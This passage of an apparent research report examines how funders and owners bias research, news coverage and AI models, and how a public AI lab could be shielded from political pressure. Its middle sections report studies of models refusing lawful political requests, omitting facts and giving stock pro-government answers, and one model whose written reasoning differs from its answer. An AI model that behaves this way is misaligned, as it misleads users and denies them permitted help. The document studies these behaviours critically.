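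### Companies and their products

The best evidence on companies comes from medicine, because most clinical trial reports disclose who paid. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

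Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the figures for company studies would be about 64% and 67%. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

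Careless methods don't explain the gap. The companies' studies were about as sound as the others on most standard measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A company might also pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would raise its success rate without any distortion. But this wouldn't explain why the conclusions of company studies matched their own results less often. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews research on whether cholesterol-lowering drugs are worth their price, and every company-sponsored study in it favoured the sponsor's own statin, even over competing statins. Funding only promising drugs wouldn't easily explain this, because competing statins can't each be better value than the others.

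Lundh and colleagues' search ended in 2015, but more recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded with others. The difference may arise because a second funder restrains the company, or because companies share the cost of trials they are less sure about.

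None of this evidence compares companies with governments directly. Lundh and colleagues' comparison group includes every other funding source, so it doesn't isolate public agencies. Drug trials are also a favorable case for governments, because a health ministry usually has no product to sell.

### Governments and their policies

In evaluations of government policy, by contrast, the funder has something to defend. For *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), staff and students at the London School of Economics surveyed academics who had recently done such work for British government departments. Of the 357 they contacted, 204 replied.

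Departments asked 33% of the academics for one or two substantial changes to their draft findings, and 19% for more. A change counted as substantial if it affected how readers would interpret the findings or how much weight they would give them. Of 89 academics who received such requests, 20% made the changes, 74% compromised and 5% refused. Some requests may have corrected real mistakes, but others clearly didn't. One official demanded an extra analysis because they thought it would make a programme look better, then wanted it removed when it didn't. The researcher refused, and the department's team emailed and phoned four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the executive summary.

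These late edits seem to have mattered less than decisions at the start.

| Who set the research questions | Academics | Share whose reports supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers alone | 43 | 23% |
| The department alone | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

In one example respondents gave, a department wouldn't let researchers compare its scheme with a realistic control group. In another, officials replaced the whole sample of case studies so that it was more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy.

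By contrast, only 15% of academics who made every change a department asked for wrote supportive reports, compared with 46% of those who received no requests. Departments probably ask for changes mainly when a report is critical, and the changes rarely make it favourable.

The gap between 23% and 50% does not show that governments distort findings more than drug companies, whose ratio was 1.34. The survey compares projects that all had government money, and departments may leave the questions open mainly when they already suspect that a policy is failing. Academics also have an interest in appearing independent, so they may have exaggerated how firmly they resisted. Some said that research managers inside the department protected them from the officials in charge of the policy.

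### Surveys that cover both

McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked about public and private funders together. They contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve people's diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use, and asked about seven kinds of interference, such as delaying results until after an election. Half the researchers responded, and 18 of the 98 who answered these questions reported at least one kind.

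| Who funded the trial | Authors reporting interference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency with other duties, such as a health department | 9 | 28% |
| A government agency that only funds research | 5 | 19% |
| A company | 0 | 0% |
| A charity | 0 | 0% |

The survey's sample is too small to show whether companies interfere less than governments, even though it found no interference by companies. Companies also have little reason to fund trials on helping people to drink less. If the sample included only five company-funded trials, and companies generally interfered with one trial in five, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of finding no interference. The survey also started from published papers, so it missed any trial that a funder had kept entirely unpublished.

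The difference between the two groups of government agencies could also be due to chance, although it fits the British survey. A health department has more policies to defend than an agency that only funds research. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, which found that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed research on alcohol pricing. Parliament decided on minimum prices without seeing the research.

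A survey of Australian ecologists, with 220 responses, comes closer to a direct comparison, though it asked about employers instead of funders. *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences* (Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues, 2020) reports that 34% of respondents in government said their employer had unduly modified their work by playing down or hiding environmental damage, compared with 30% in industry and 5% in universities. Employers had forbidden 52% of the scientists in government, 38% in industry and 9% in universities to speak publicly about their research.

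The respondents were volunteers, so these figures can't show how common interference is. The "industry" group was mostly environmental consultants and included campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations. Still, government and industry respondents reported undue changes at similar rates, and university respondents reported them far less often. University researchers often depend on public money too, so whether the money is public probably matters less than whether a scientist works directly for someone the results could embarrass. There was some interference at universities too. One researcher said their university had disliked a proposed article about mining because a mining company was funding the university.

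### Who owns the news

An AI model resembles a news outlet more than a drug trial, because the public can get information from it on almost any subject. *Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) identified who controlled the five largest newspapers and television stations in each of 97 countries in 1999. On average, the state controlled 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the stations. Families controlled most of the rest.

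Djankov and colleagues found that countries with more state-owned newspapers had fewer political rights, weaker civil liberties and more corruption. On a scale of political rights from 0 to 1, a country whose state owned all the large newspapers scored about 0.18 lower than one whose state owned none. This estimate adjusts for income, school enrolment, how autocratic the country was and how much of the economy the state owned. The result held when they left out the rich countries of the OECD.

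The study still doesn't show that state ownership caused the harm. The state owned 61% of the newspaper market in the African countries studied and none of it in western Europe, and autocratic governments owned much more than democratic ones. The statistical adjustments remove these differences only as far as the measures capture them. Suppose two countries have the same autocracy score, but one president is much more afraid of criticism than the other. That president might buy up newspapers and also jail opponents. State ownership of newspapers would then be correlated with poor political rights, even if selling the newspapers would change nothing. Djankov and colleagues accept that some unmeasured difference may explain their results, though they point out that it would have to involve the state's interest in controlling information.

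We can't infer much about a television station's news from state ownership alone. State-owned stations had 89% of the audience of the largest channels in Switzerland and all of it in Myanmar, but few people would expect the same news in both countries. The link between ownership and political freedom was also much weaker for television than for newspapers. Djankov and colleagues suggest that private newspapers keep state television in check, and they found the worst outcomes where the state owned both. This fits Besley and Prat's condition, under which the outcome depends on whether the government silences the last independent outlet.

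Comparing outlets within one country avoids most of these problems. Djankov and colleagues report figures from election monitors in Ukraine, who measured how four television channels covered a presidential race.

| Channel | Owner | Election coverage given to the incumbent | Share of that coverage that was positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | The state | 51% | 75% |
| Inter | Private, including a senior member of parliament | 48.5% | 73% |
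| 1+1 | Private, with a non-voting state stake | 34% | 50% |
| STB | Private | 23% | 40% |

The state channel was the most biased, with Inter close behind. Four channels in one election prove little by themselves, but the table suggests private ownership protects an outlet from bias only if the owner isn't close to the government.

### Paying private newspapers

Governments can also influence newspapers they don't own by advertising in them. Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011), in *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, measured how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to government corruption between 1998 and 2007. When a newspaper received more government advertising, it gave these scandals less space. A one-standard-deviation increase in advertising went with a drop in coverage of almost a quarter of a front page a month.

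Political sympathy doesn't easily explain this, because the pattern appeared within the same newspaper under the same president. It also disappeared for scandals that didn't involve the government. The study can't show whether advertising softened the coverage or officials withdrew advertising from critical newspapers, but both would be forms of pressure. For example, after the newspaper *Río Negro* reported in December 2002 on a bribery scandal involving a provincial governor, the province withdrew nearly all its advertising. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this violated the newspaper's right to free speech. Outside scandal coverage, *El framing de la economía en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022) found that local newspapers with national government advertising were more likely to present national economic news positively.

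Hungary provides stronger evidence, because some newspapers there suddenly gained or lost political connections. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, conclude that the government and friendly media owners traded advertising for softer coverage of corruption, although the owners' own politics also played a part. In their 2017 working paper, they follow the businessman Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. When Simicska's group bought the free newspaper Metropol in 2011, state-owned firms raised the paper's share of their print advertising from 20% to 50% in one month, but private advertisers made no similar change.

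After Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015, state-owned firms cut the share of advertising going to Simicska's two newspapers from 60% to 20%, and the main one began to report corruption about as often as its left-wing rival. Szeidl and Szucs estimate that each dollar of advertising given to a friendly outlet cost the government about $1.90. Besley and Prat call this cost per dollar τ.

Newspapers also favour private advertisers. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) studied how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less space to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them regularly over the previous two years, especially when the defect was serious. Competition for readers reduced this bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising increased it. Beattie and colleagues also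 found some evidence that the reduced coverage led to more road deaths.

### Which answers each would bend

In these studies, companies distorted findings to favour a product, while governments distorted them to favour a policy or the people in power. If AI labs behave the same way, the risk of distortion depends on what a user asks.

| Question to the model | Likely slant at a company's lab | Likely slant at a public lab |
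|---|---|---|
| Which AI service should my firm buy? | Towards the company's own | Little, unless the state sells one |
| Is this car safe? | Towards yes, if the maker advertises with the company | Little, unless the state owns the maker or approved the car |
| Did the government's job scheme work? | Little, unless the company wants government contracts | Towards yes |
| Did the minister take bribes? | Little, unless the minister can reward or punish the company | Towards doubt or silence |
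| Should the law restrict AI companies more? | Towards no | Towards current policy |
| How do vaccines work? | Little | Little, unless the government has taken a side |

The division isn't perfect, since Musk's interest in Grok's answers was political. But it matters for users who can compare models, because rival companies want to sell different products and their biases partly cancel out. Someone who read every statin study would notice that each sponsor preferred its own drug. A country has only one national government, and a second public lab under the same ministers would probably lean the same way as the first. Company models would then be the natural check on a public model's answers about the job scheme or the minister, provided the companies didn't depend on government favours.

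The reverse is true for the second-to-last question in the table. AI companies compete, but none of them wants strict regulation of its own business, so five company models might share the same slant. A public model could expose that slant, even if it had a bias of its own.

Checking a model's facts wouldn't be enough to detect either bias. In the drug studies, the conclusions often went further than the results, and a model could likewise give accurate figures about a product but recommend it too warmly. The British survey suggests a different danger at a public lab. If a ministry chose the test questions, it could leave out any about its own failures, and the model could still pass every test.

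## Do models built with state money or under state ownership show different values?

If governments mostly distort findings to protect their policies and leaders, the models they own or fund should be the least willing to criticise them. Researchers have put political questions to models from several countries, and so far the developer's country predicts the answers better than the developer's ownership does. In China, private companies produce models that avoid the subjects their government avoids. But the evidence on ownership and funding is much thinner than the evidence on country, because few tests include state-owned developers and hardly any include publicly funded ones in democracies.

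### Refusals, omissions and slant

Most of these tests put the same questions to several models, often in several languages. Researchers look for refusals, omissions of important information, and slant towards one side. Scoring these separately helps because a model that never refuses may still leave out every fact that embarrasses a government.

For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They sorted the refusals by likely cause. An error message, or the same stock sentence in reply to many questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal in varied wording more probably comes from the model's training, although sometimes the model doesn't know the person.

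The study counted an omission when a model's description of a politician left out a particular crime that at least 80% of the models accused that politician of. Most of the models were Western, so this method may penalise a Russian or Chinese model for departing from a Western view. At least 80% of the models agreed on an accusation for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so a single omission could move a model's score for that group by 11 points.

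In one experiment in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and the other to the same question in English. They read both answers in the same language, without labels, and chose the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, so they weren't just reacting to the style of the Chinese answers.

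### Two Russian models with different owners

Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers that Noels and colleagues collected, but were very unevenly spread. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian, and more often about people born in Russia than about people born elsewhere. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

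Western models refused too. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, had the highest refusal rate among them, followed by the French company Mistral's model. Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries. No law required this, so Google may have wanted to avoid controversy in its main markets.

The two Russian models allow a rough comparison of owners within one country. The Russian state holds just over half the shares in Sberbank, the bank that makes GigaChat. Yandex, which makes YandexGPT, has belonged to a group of private Russian investors since 2024. Both models had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both used stock refusals. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, gave more refusals in varied wording, and was among the models with the most omissions. If state ownership were the main cause of refusals, GigaChat should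 have been clearly more restrictive than YandexGPT.

This is weak evidence that ownership makes no difference, because it rests on one model from each company. The YandexGPT model was a "Lite" version, and its short answers left less room for detail. Some of its refusals may also reflect Yandex's main business, web search. For example, when asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many websites covered the subject and linked to Yandex's search page.

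Yandex isn't fully independent of the state either. In 2019 it gave a foundation the power to block certain deals on national-interest grounds. Both companies are also subject to the same laws, including the ban on "discrediting" the Russian army. The comparison suggests that private ownership protects a model very little when the government can prosecute the owner.

### China's rule and the companies that follow it

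China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

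The companies decide how to comply, and the Cyberspace Administration of China checks the results. Its staff have audited models by asking them politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their filters for political content. The government didn't have to own any of these companies or pay for their models.

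Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

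Chinese models may refuse more partly because they are weaker or trained on different text, but two further comparisons suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Refusal rates also varied much less with the language of the question, Chinese or English, than with the developer's country.

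ChatGLM, which grew out of research at Tsinghua, a public university, is an exception. Pan and Xu can't tell whether its refusal rate is low because of academic freedom or because the version tested dated from before the rule took effect.

DeepSeek, by contrast, is a private company whose founder also runs a hedge fund. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. It returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. For another 72, or 11%, its reasoning addressed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. But that comparison group is small, and a model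 that failed on 13% of topics regardless of subject would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 20.

A test that counted only refusals would miss most of R1's censorship. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 questions in English that R1 censored, after removing any that other companies' models flagged as harmful. In 97% of cases, instead of refusing, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer supporting the Chinese government's position, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. The behaviour continued when the researchers ran R1 on their own computers, so it must be in the model's weights, and anyone who builds on those weights may inherit it.

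### Changing only the place

A comparison of Chinese and American models mixes several causes, because the models differ in their training text, their developers' habits and the laws that apply to them. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition about pensions, and made three versions of each, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

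The study tested four American models and four from private Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The table shows how often each group refused requests in English.

| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

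General caution can't explain the difference between the rows, because the requests were otherwise identical. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people. They refused 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion alone and 60% of requests for help mobilising others. Refusals also rose, from 24% to 54%, when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead to demonstrations. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

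The American models also refused more often when the place was China, although no Chinese law required them to. This may reflect caution about users' safety, since organising a protest in Beijing can lead to arrest. The gap in refusals between China and a foreign democracy was 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones. If such caution affects both groups equally, it wouldn't explain about 39 points of the Chinese models' gap.

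Language also changed the form of the censorship. Evasions, in which the model avoided helping without openly refusing, made up 2% of the Chinese models' political answers in English and 23% in Chinese. Counting only open refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler comparison, which shows how fragile such tests can be. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But about a quarter of the ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. They don't claim that Chinese law caused any of their results, since they observed only how the models behaved.

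Other research found that country had less effect. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused political content with little or no harmful intent, and that neither a model's size nor the country in question affected the pattern of refusals. Its prompts came from existing controversial or censored material and differed in more than the country, so Liu and colleagues' matched requests are better evidence on the effect of country. But Llama's refusals show that a company can make its model avoid politics without a censorship law requiring it.

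### Ratings of presidents

A model can refuse to discuss a leader without favouring that leader. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a study in a Harvard journal, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on their handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

DeepSeek rated China's president, Xi Jinping, higher than the other models did, especially when asked in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan its highest scores among countries and regions. Mistral's model didn't rate Macron higher than the others did. Grok was very positive about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whom Elon Musk had criticised.

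Neither the developer's country nor its owner predicted these ratings well. Chang and colleagues suspect that many of the models' opinions came from Western news, which would explain why DeepSeek rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights.

The ratings may understate how much governments and owners influence what users read. DeepSeek's reasoning about Xi once included a statement that it had to be "extremely careful" and avoid his domestic policies, and its answer then expressed firm support for his leadership. A score of 3 out of 5 wouldn't show that. The study also used the API, so its results wouldn't reflect any instructions that xAI gave Grok only on X.

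### Values that come with the training text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* also measured how much state media ends up in training text, using the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open dataset. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites, so a lab couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

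Even a small amount of such text can change a model's answers. The researchers trained Llama 2, an American model that had seen little Chinese, on 6,400 scripted articles. When they asked it about China in Chinese, almost 80% of its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Companies train on far larger and more varied collections, so the effect on their models may be smaller. But *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of this kind of bias in every model it evaluated.

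A lab can also take on values from other developers' models, as earlier versions of OLMo probably did from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Swiss researchers behind Apertus relied on other models too, according to their technical report, *Apertus* (2025). An early version of Apertus, two models from Meta and three from Alibaba wrote sample answers to about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B then scored every answer from 1 to 9 against the Swiss charter. The same model had decided which prompts were controversial, and it agreed with human volunteers 73% of the time.

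A model from a private company under Chinese law therefore helped to shape the values of a Swiss public model. One of the five was Qwen 2.5 72B, and Noels and colleagues had found that a version of it refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. The charter probably limited the effect, because Qwen3-32B had to score answers against Swiss principles. But if it gave low scores to frank answers about Taiwan, Apertus would have learned to avoid such answers. There is no evidence that this happened. Apertus's weights are public, so anyone could check by giving it Liu and colleagues' requests.

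### Publicly funded models in democracies

No published test of political slant in Apertus, Spain's ALIA or Singapore's SEA-LION seems to allow a comparison with company models. OLMo is a partial exception, because Ceron and colleagues included it when they compared models' political stances with their training data. But most of OLMo's funding has been private, so we can learn little from it about the effects of public money.

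The Apertus team's survey about its charter doesn't fill this gap, because respondents didn't judge Apertus's answers to any political question. The survey covered 163 Swiss residents, and among those who passed an attention check and had an opinion, agreement with the charter's 11 principles averaged 97%. Such high agreement is unsurprising, since the principles include giving accurate answers and preventing harm, which few people would oppose.

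Journalists tested Apertus informally for Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. When they asked it to describe a single person who works in engineering and plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man from Zurich. It described a cleaner with three children who loves cooking as a Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. ChatGPT showed similar gender stereotypes, though Apertus also warned against generalising. A handful of prompts can't establish how often either model stereotypes people, but they suggest that public funding alone doesn't remove the prejudices in training text. The team has since released a new version, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which may behave differently.

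Even if someone tested SEA-LION, the results would be hard to interpret, because a slant could come from the developer of the original model. AI Singapore, the government-backed programme behind SEA-LION, has adapted models from Google, Meta and Alibaba for South-East Asian languages. A forthcoming version will use Apertus instead, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. If Apertus did acquire any of Qwen's tendencies, that version could inherit them.

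Gulf governments directly fund some models, such as Falcon, which comes from a research institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. None of the four cross-country comparisons described above included any of these models. Falcon could show how a model behaves when the state is owner, funder and lawmaker at once, but it would be weak evidence about models from a public lab in a country with independent courts and a free press.

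### How to separate the owner from the country

China would be a good place to test the effect of ownership. The state-owned companies China Telecom and China Mobile have trained models under the same rule as the private companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the state-owned companies' models refused about as often as private ones of similar size and age, ownership would seem to add little to the effect of the rule.

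In a democracy, researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' method and change only the government in each question. They might ask Apertus and a private European model to assess the same policy, once as Switzerland's and once as Austria's. Suppose Apertus criticised the policy in 40% of its answers when the policy was described as Swiss and 60% when it was described as Austrian, while the private model did so in 55% and 60%. Both models would criticise the Swiss policy less often, perhaps because of what people have written about the two countries, but the gap would be 20 points for Apertus and 5 for the private model. The extra 15 points would suggest that Apertus favours the government that pays for it, provided the two models were trained on similar text.

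## Which institutional designs have kept political pressure out?

Comparing Apertus's answers about Switzerland and Austria might show that a public lab favours the government that funds it, but only after users had read the slanted answers. Governments have tried to prevent this kind of bias in central banks, broadcasters and research funders by limiting ministers' power over them, but the results have depended on much more than the wording of the law.

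### Central banks

Politicians often want low interest rates before an election, because jobs and spending pick up quickly and the inflation comes later. Many countries therefore let an independent central bank set rates. These banks usually have a governor who serves a long term and is hard to dismiss, a clear legal goal such as stable prices, freedom from orders about rates, and no duty to lend to the government. A few also control their own budgets.

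In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published scores of how independent central banks were by law in 72 countries. Among rich countries, those with stronger legal protection had lower inflation. Among poorer ones, legal protection had no clear link to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed often. Argentine governors had a legal term of four years, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Even in rich countries, the law may not have reduced inflation, since voters who hate inflation might demand both low inflation and an independent bank.

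Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who opposes high interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 80% in 2022. A president can also pressure central bankers without dismissing them. White House tapes recorded Richard Nixon urging US Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election.

Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can overrule the Bank in an emergency, but only through an order that it puts before parliament, and it has never done so.

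Parliament could set a public AI lab's aims in the same way and let protected staff decide how to meet them, which is roughly the division Maskin and Tirole's theory supports. But central banks have two advantages that a lab would lack. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, while no comparable figure exists for a model's honesty. Investors also sell a country's currency within hours if its president dismisses a respected governor, whereas nobody would lose money overnight if a minister replaced the head of an AI lab.

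### Two rulings on one day

Congress could once protect the heads of many agencies from dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of that protection but kept it for the Federal Reserve.

The first case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because they didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that this limit was unconstitutional, overruling a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on the president's behalf.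 The commission clearly uses executive power, because it writes binding rules, penalises companies and takes them to court. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which are now on "precarious legal footing" according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The other case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, five U.S. Supreme Court justices let her stay while she fights the dismissal. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, held that courts can review a president's reasons, and that those reasons must show that the governor is unfit for the job, not just that the president wants a "more congenial" replacement. Trump also had to tell Cook his evidence and give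 her a chance to answer it. The Court hasn't decided whether he can dismiss her.

Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve mainly by its history. The country's founders kept the First Bank of the United States out of the president's control, and he regards the Federal Reserve as its successor. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, and privately owned regional banks share in its decisions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). If protection depends on having a predecessor from the 1790s, an AI lab will have difficulty qualifying, however much it needs independence.

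### Could a public AI lab still protect its leaders?

The Slaughter ruling left a gap for bodies that exercise "no part of the executive power". Roberts noted that Congress has chartered organisations with no such power, including the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University. He also cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue people with powers to investigate and inform. A lab that only trained and published models would not regulate anyone, so it would have a reasonable argument for protection.

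The US Institute of Peace made a similar argument, which has failed so far. Congress created the institute in 1984 as an independent non-profit and limited the grounds for dismissing its board members. Trump dismissed the appointed members in March 2025 without citing any of those grounds. In *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit let the dismissals take effect while the case continued. The panel included Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the ruling against Anthropic. The institute helped warring parties negotiate and gave grants and training to foreigners. The judges considered this foreign policy, and therefore probably a substantial use of executive power, even though the institute regulated nobody.

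A court would probably look at several facts about a lab.

| Fact | Helps the case for protection | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others | The lab only builds and publishes models | It approves or bans companies' models |
| Main users | Schools, researchers and the public | The armed forces or diplomats |
| Use in government | Officials consult the model | The model decides benefit claims |
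| Choice of directors | Mostly people outside government | The government, permanently |
| Whom it serves | Congress | A department or the president |

Under the test that the appeals court applied to the institute, a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it, it serves government objectives, and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If universities and scientific societies chose most of a lab's board, the lab wouldn't count as part of the government, and the president's power to dismiss executive officials shouldn't apply to it.

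Congress could also keep the lab in the legislative branch, since Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. But as Roberts pointed out, insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it, so the lab would be more exposed to pressure from committee chairs.

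Placing the lab inside the Federal Reserve seems appealing but risky, because Roberts warned that the ruling doesn't suggest Congress could give the Fed regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. Building a chatbot isn't regulation, but it is even less connected to monetary policy than those powers are.

If a court rejected all these arguments, voting rules could still help. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority, before an agency acts. Suppose a lab has seven board members, no more than four from one party, and needs five votes to change its model specification. If the president dismissed the three members from outside the president's party, the remaining four couldn't change the specification. The lab could keep running its model under the old specification for months,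 whereas a regulator that can't act is nearly useless. To change the specification, the president would need replacements who supported the change and, if the law required it, the Senate's consent. The voting rule would also have to cover system prompts, or one employee could get round it in minutes by editing the prompt.

That employee's own protection is uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Slaughter opinion contains "exceptionally broad" language. The newspaper reported that this language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS* notes that the Court didn't decide whether he has that control. An American lab would protect its staff more reliably by employing them outside the government.

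### Broadcasters

In 1967 Congress designed US public broadcasting to limit government interference. It created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit, to distribute federal money to local stations under a formula set by law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) describes the protections. The president appointed the corporation's board with the Senate's consent, no more than a bare majority could belong to one party, and the law forbade any federal official to exercise "direction, supervision, or control" over the corporation or the stations it funded.

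These rules worked fairly well against the president. When Trump tried to dismiss three board members in April 2025, the corporation had recently changed its bylaws to make directors harder to remove. Judge Randolph Moss refused to issue an injunction but said the three could keep their seats, Stempel reported for Reuters. Moss added that the president couldn't quickly change the board's policy by dismissing members, because the Senate had to approve any replacements.

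At Trump's request, Congress then cancelled over $1 billion of the corporation's funding in July 2025, including money it had approved two years ahead to make this kind of pressure harder. The corporation was already closing down when both sides asked Moss to dismiss its lawsuit as pointless in January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump*. Stations lost very different shares of their budgets. The corporation's grants had provided about 37% for Lakeland PBS in rural Minnesota and 10.8% for Aspen Public Radio.

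In March 2026 Moss struck down a separate order from Trump telling all federal agencies to stop funding the national networks NPR and PBS. He held that Trump was punishing them for their views, but accepted that a government may choose which views to convey in its own speech. A court might treat a government AI lab's model as government speech, which would let the president decide what it conveys. A private non-profit lab with public grants could sue as NPR did, though NPR's victory didn't restore the money Congress had cancelled.

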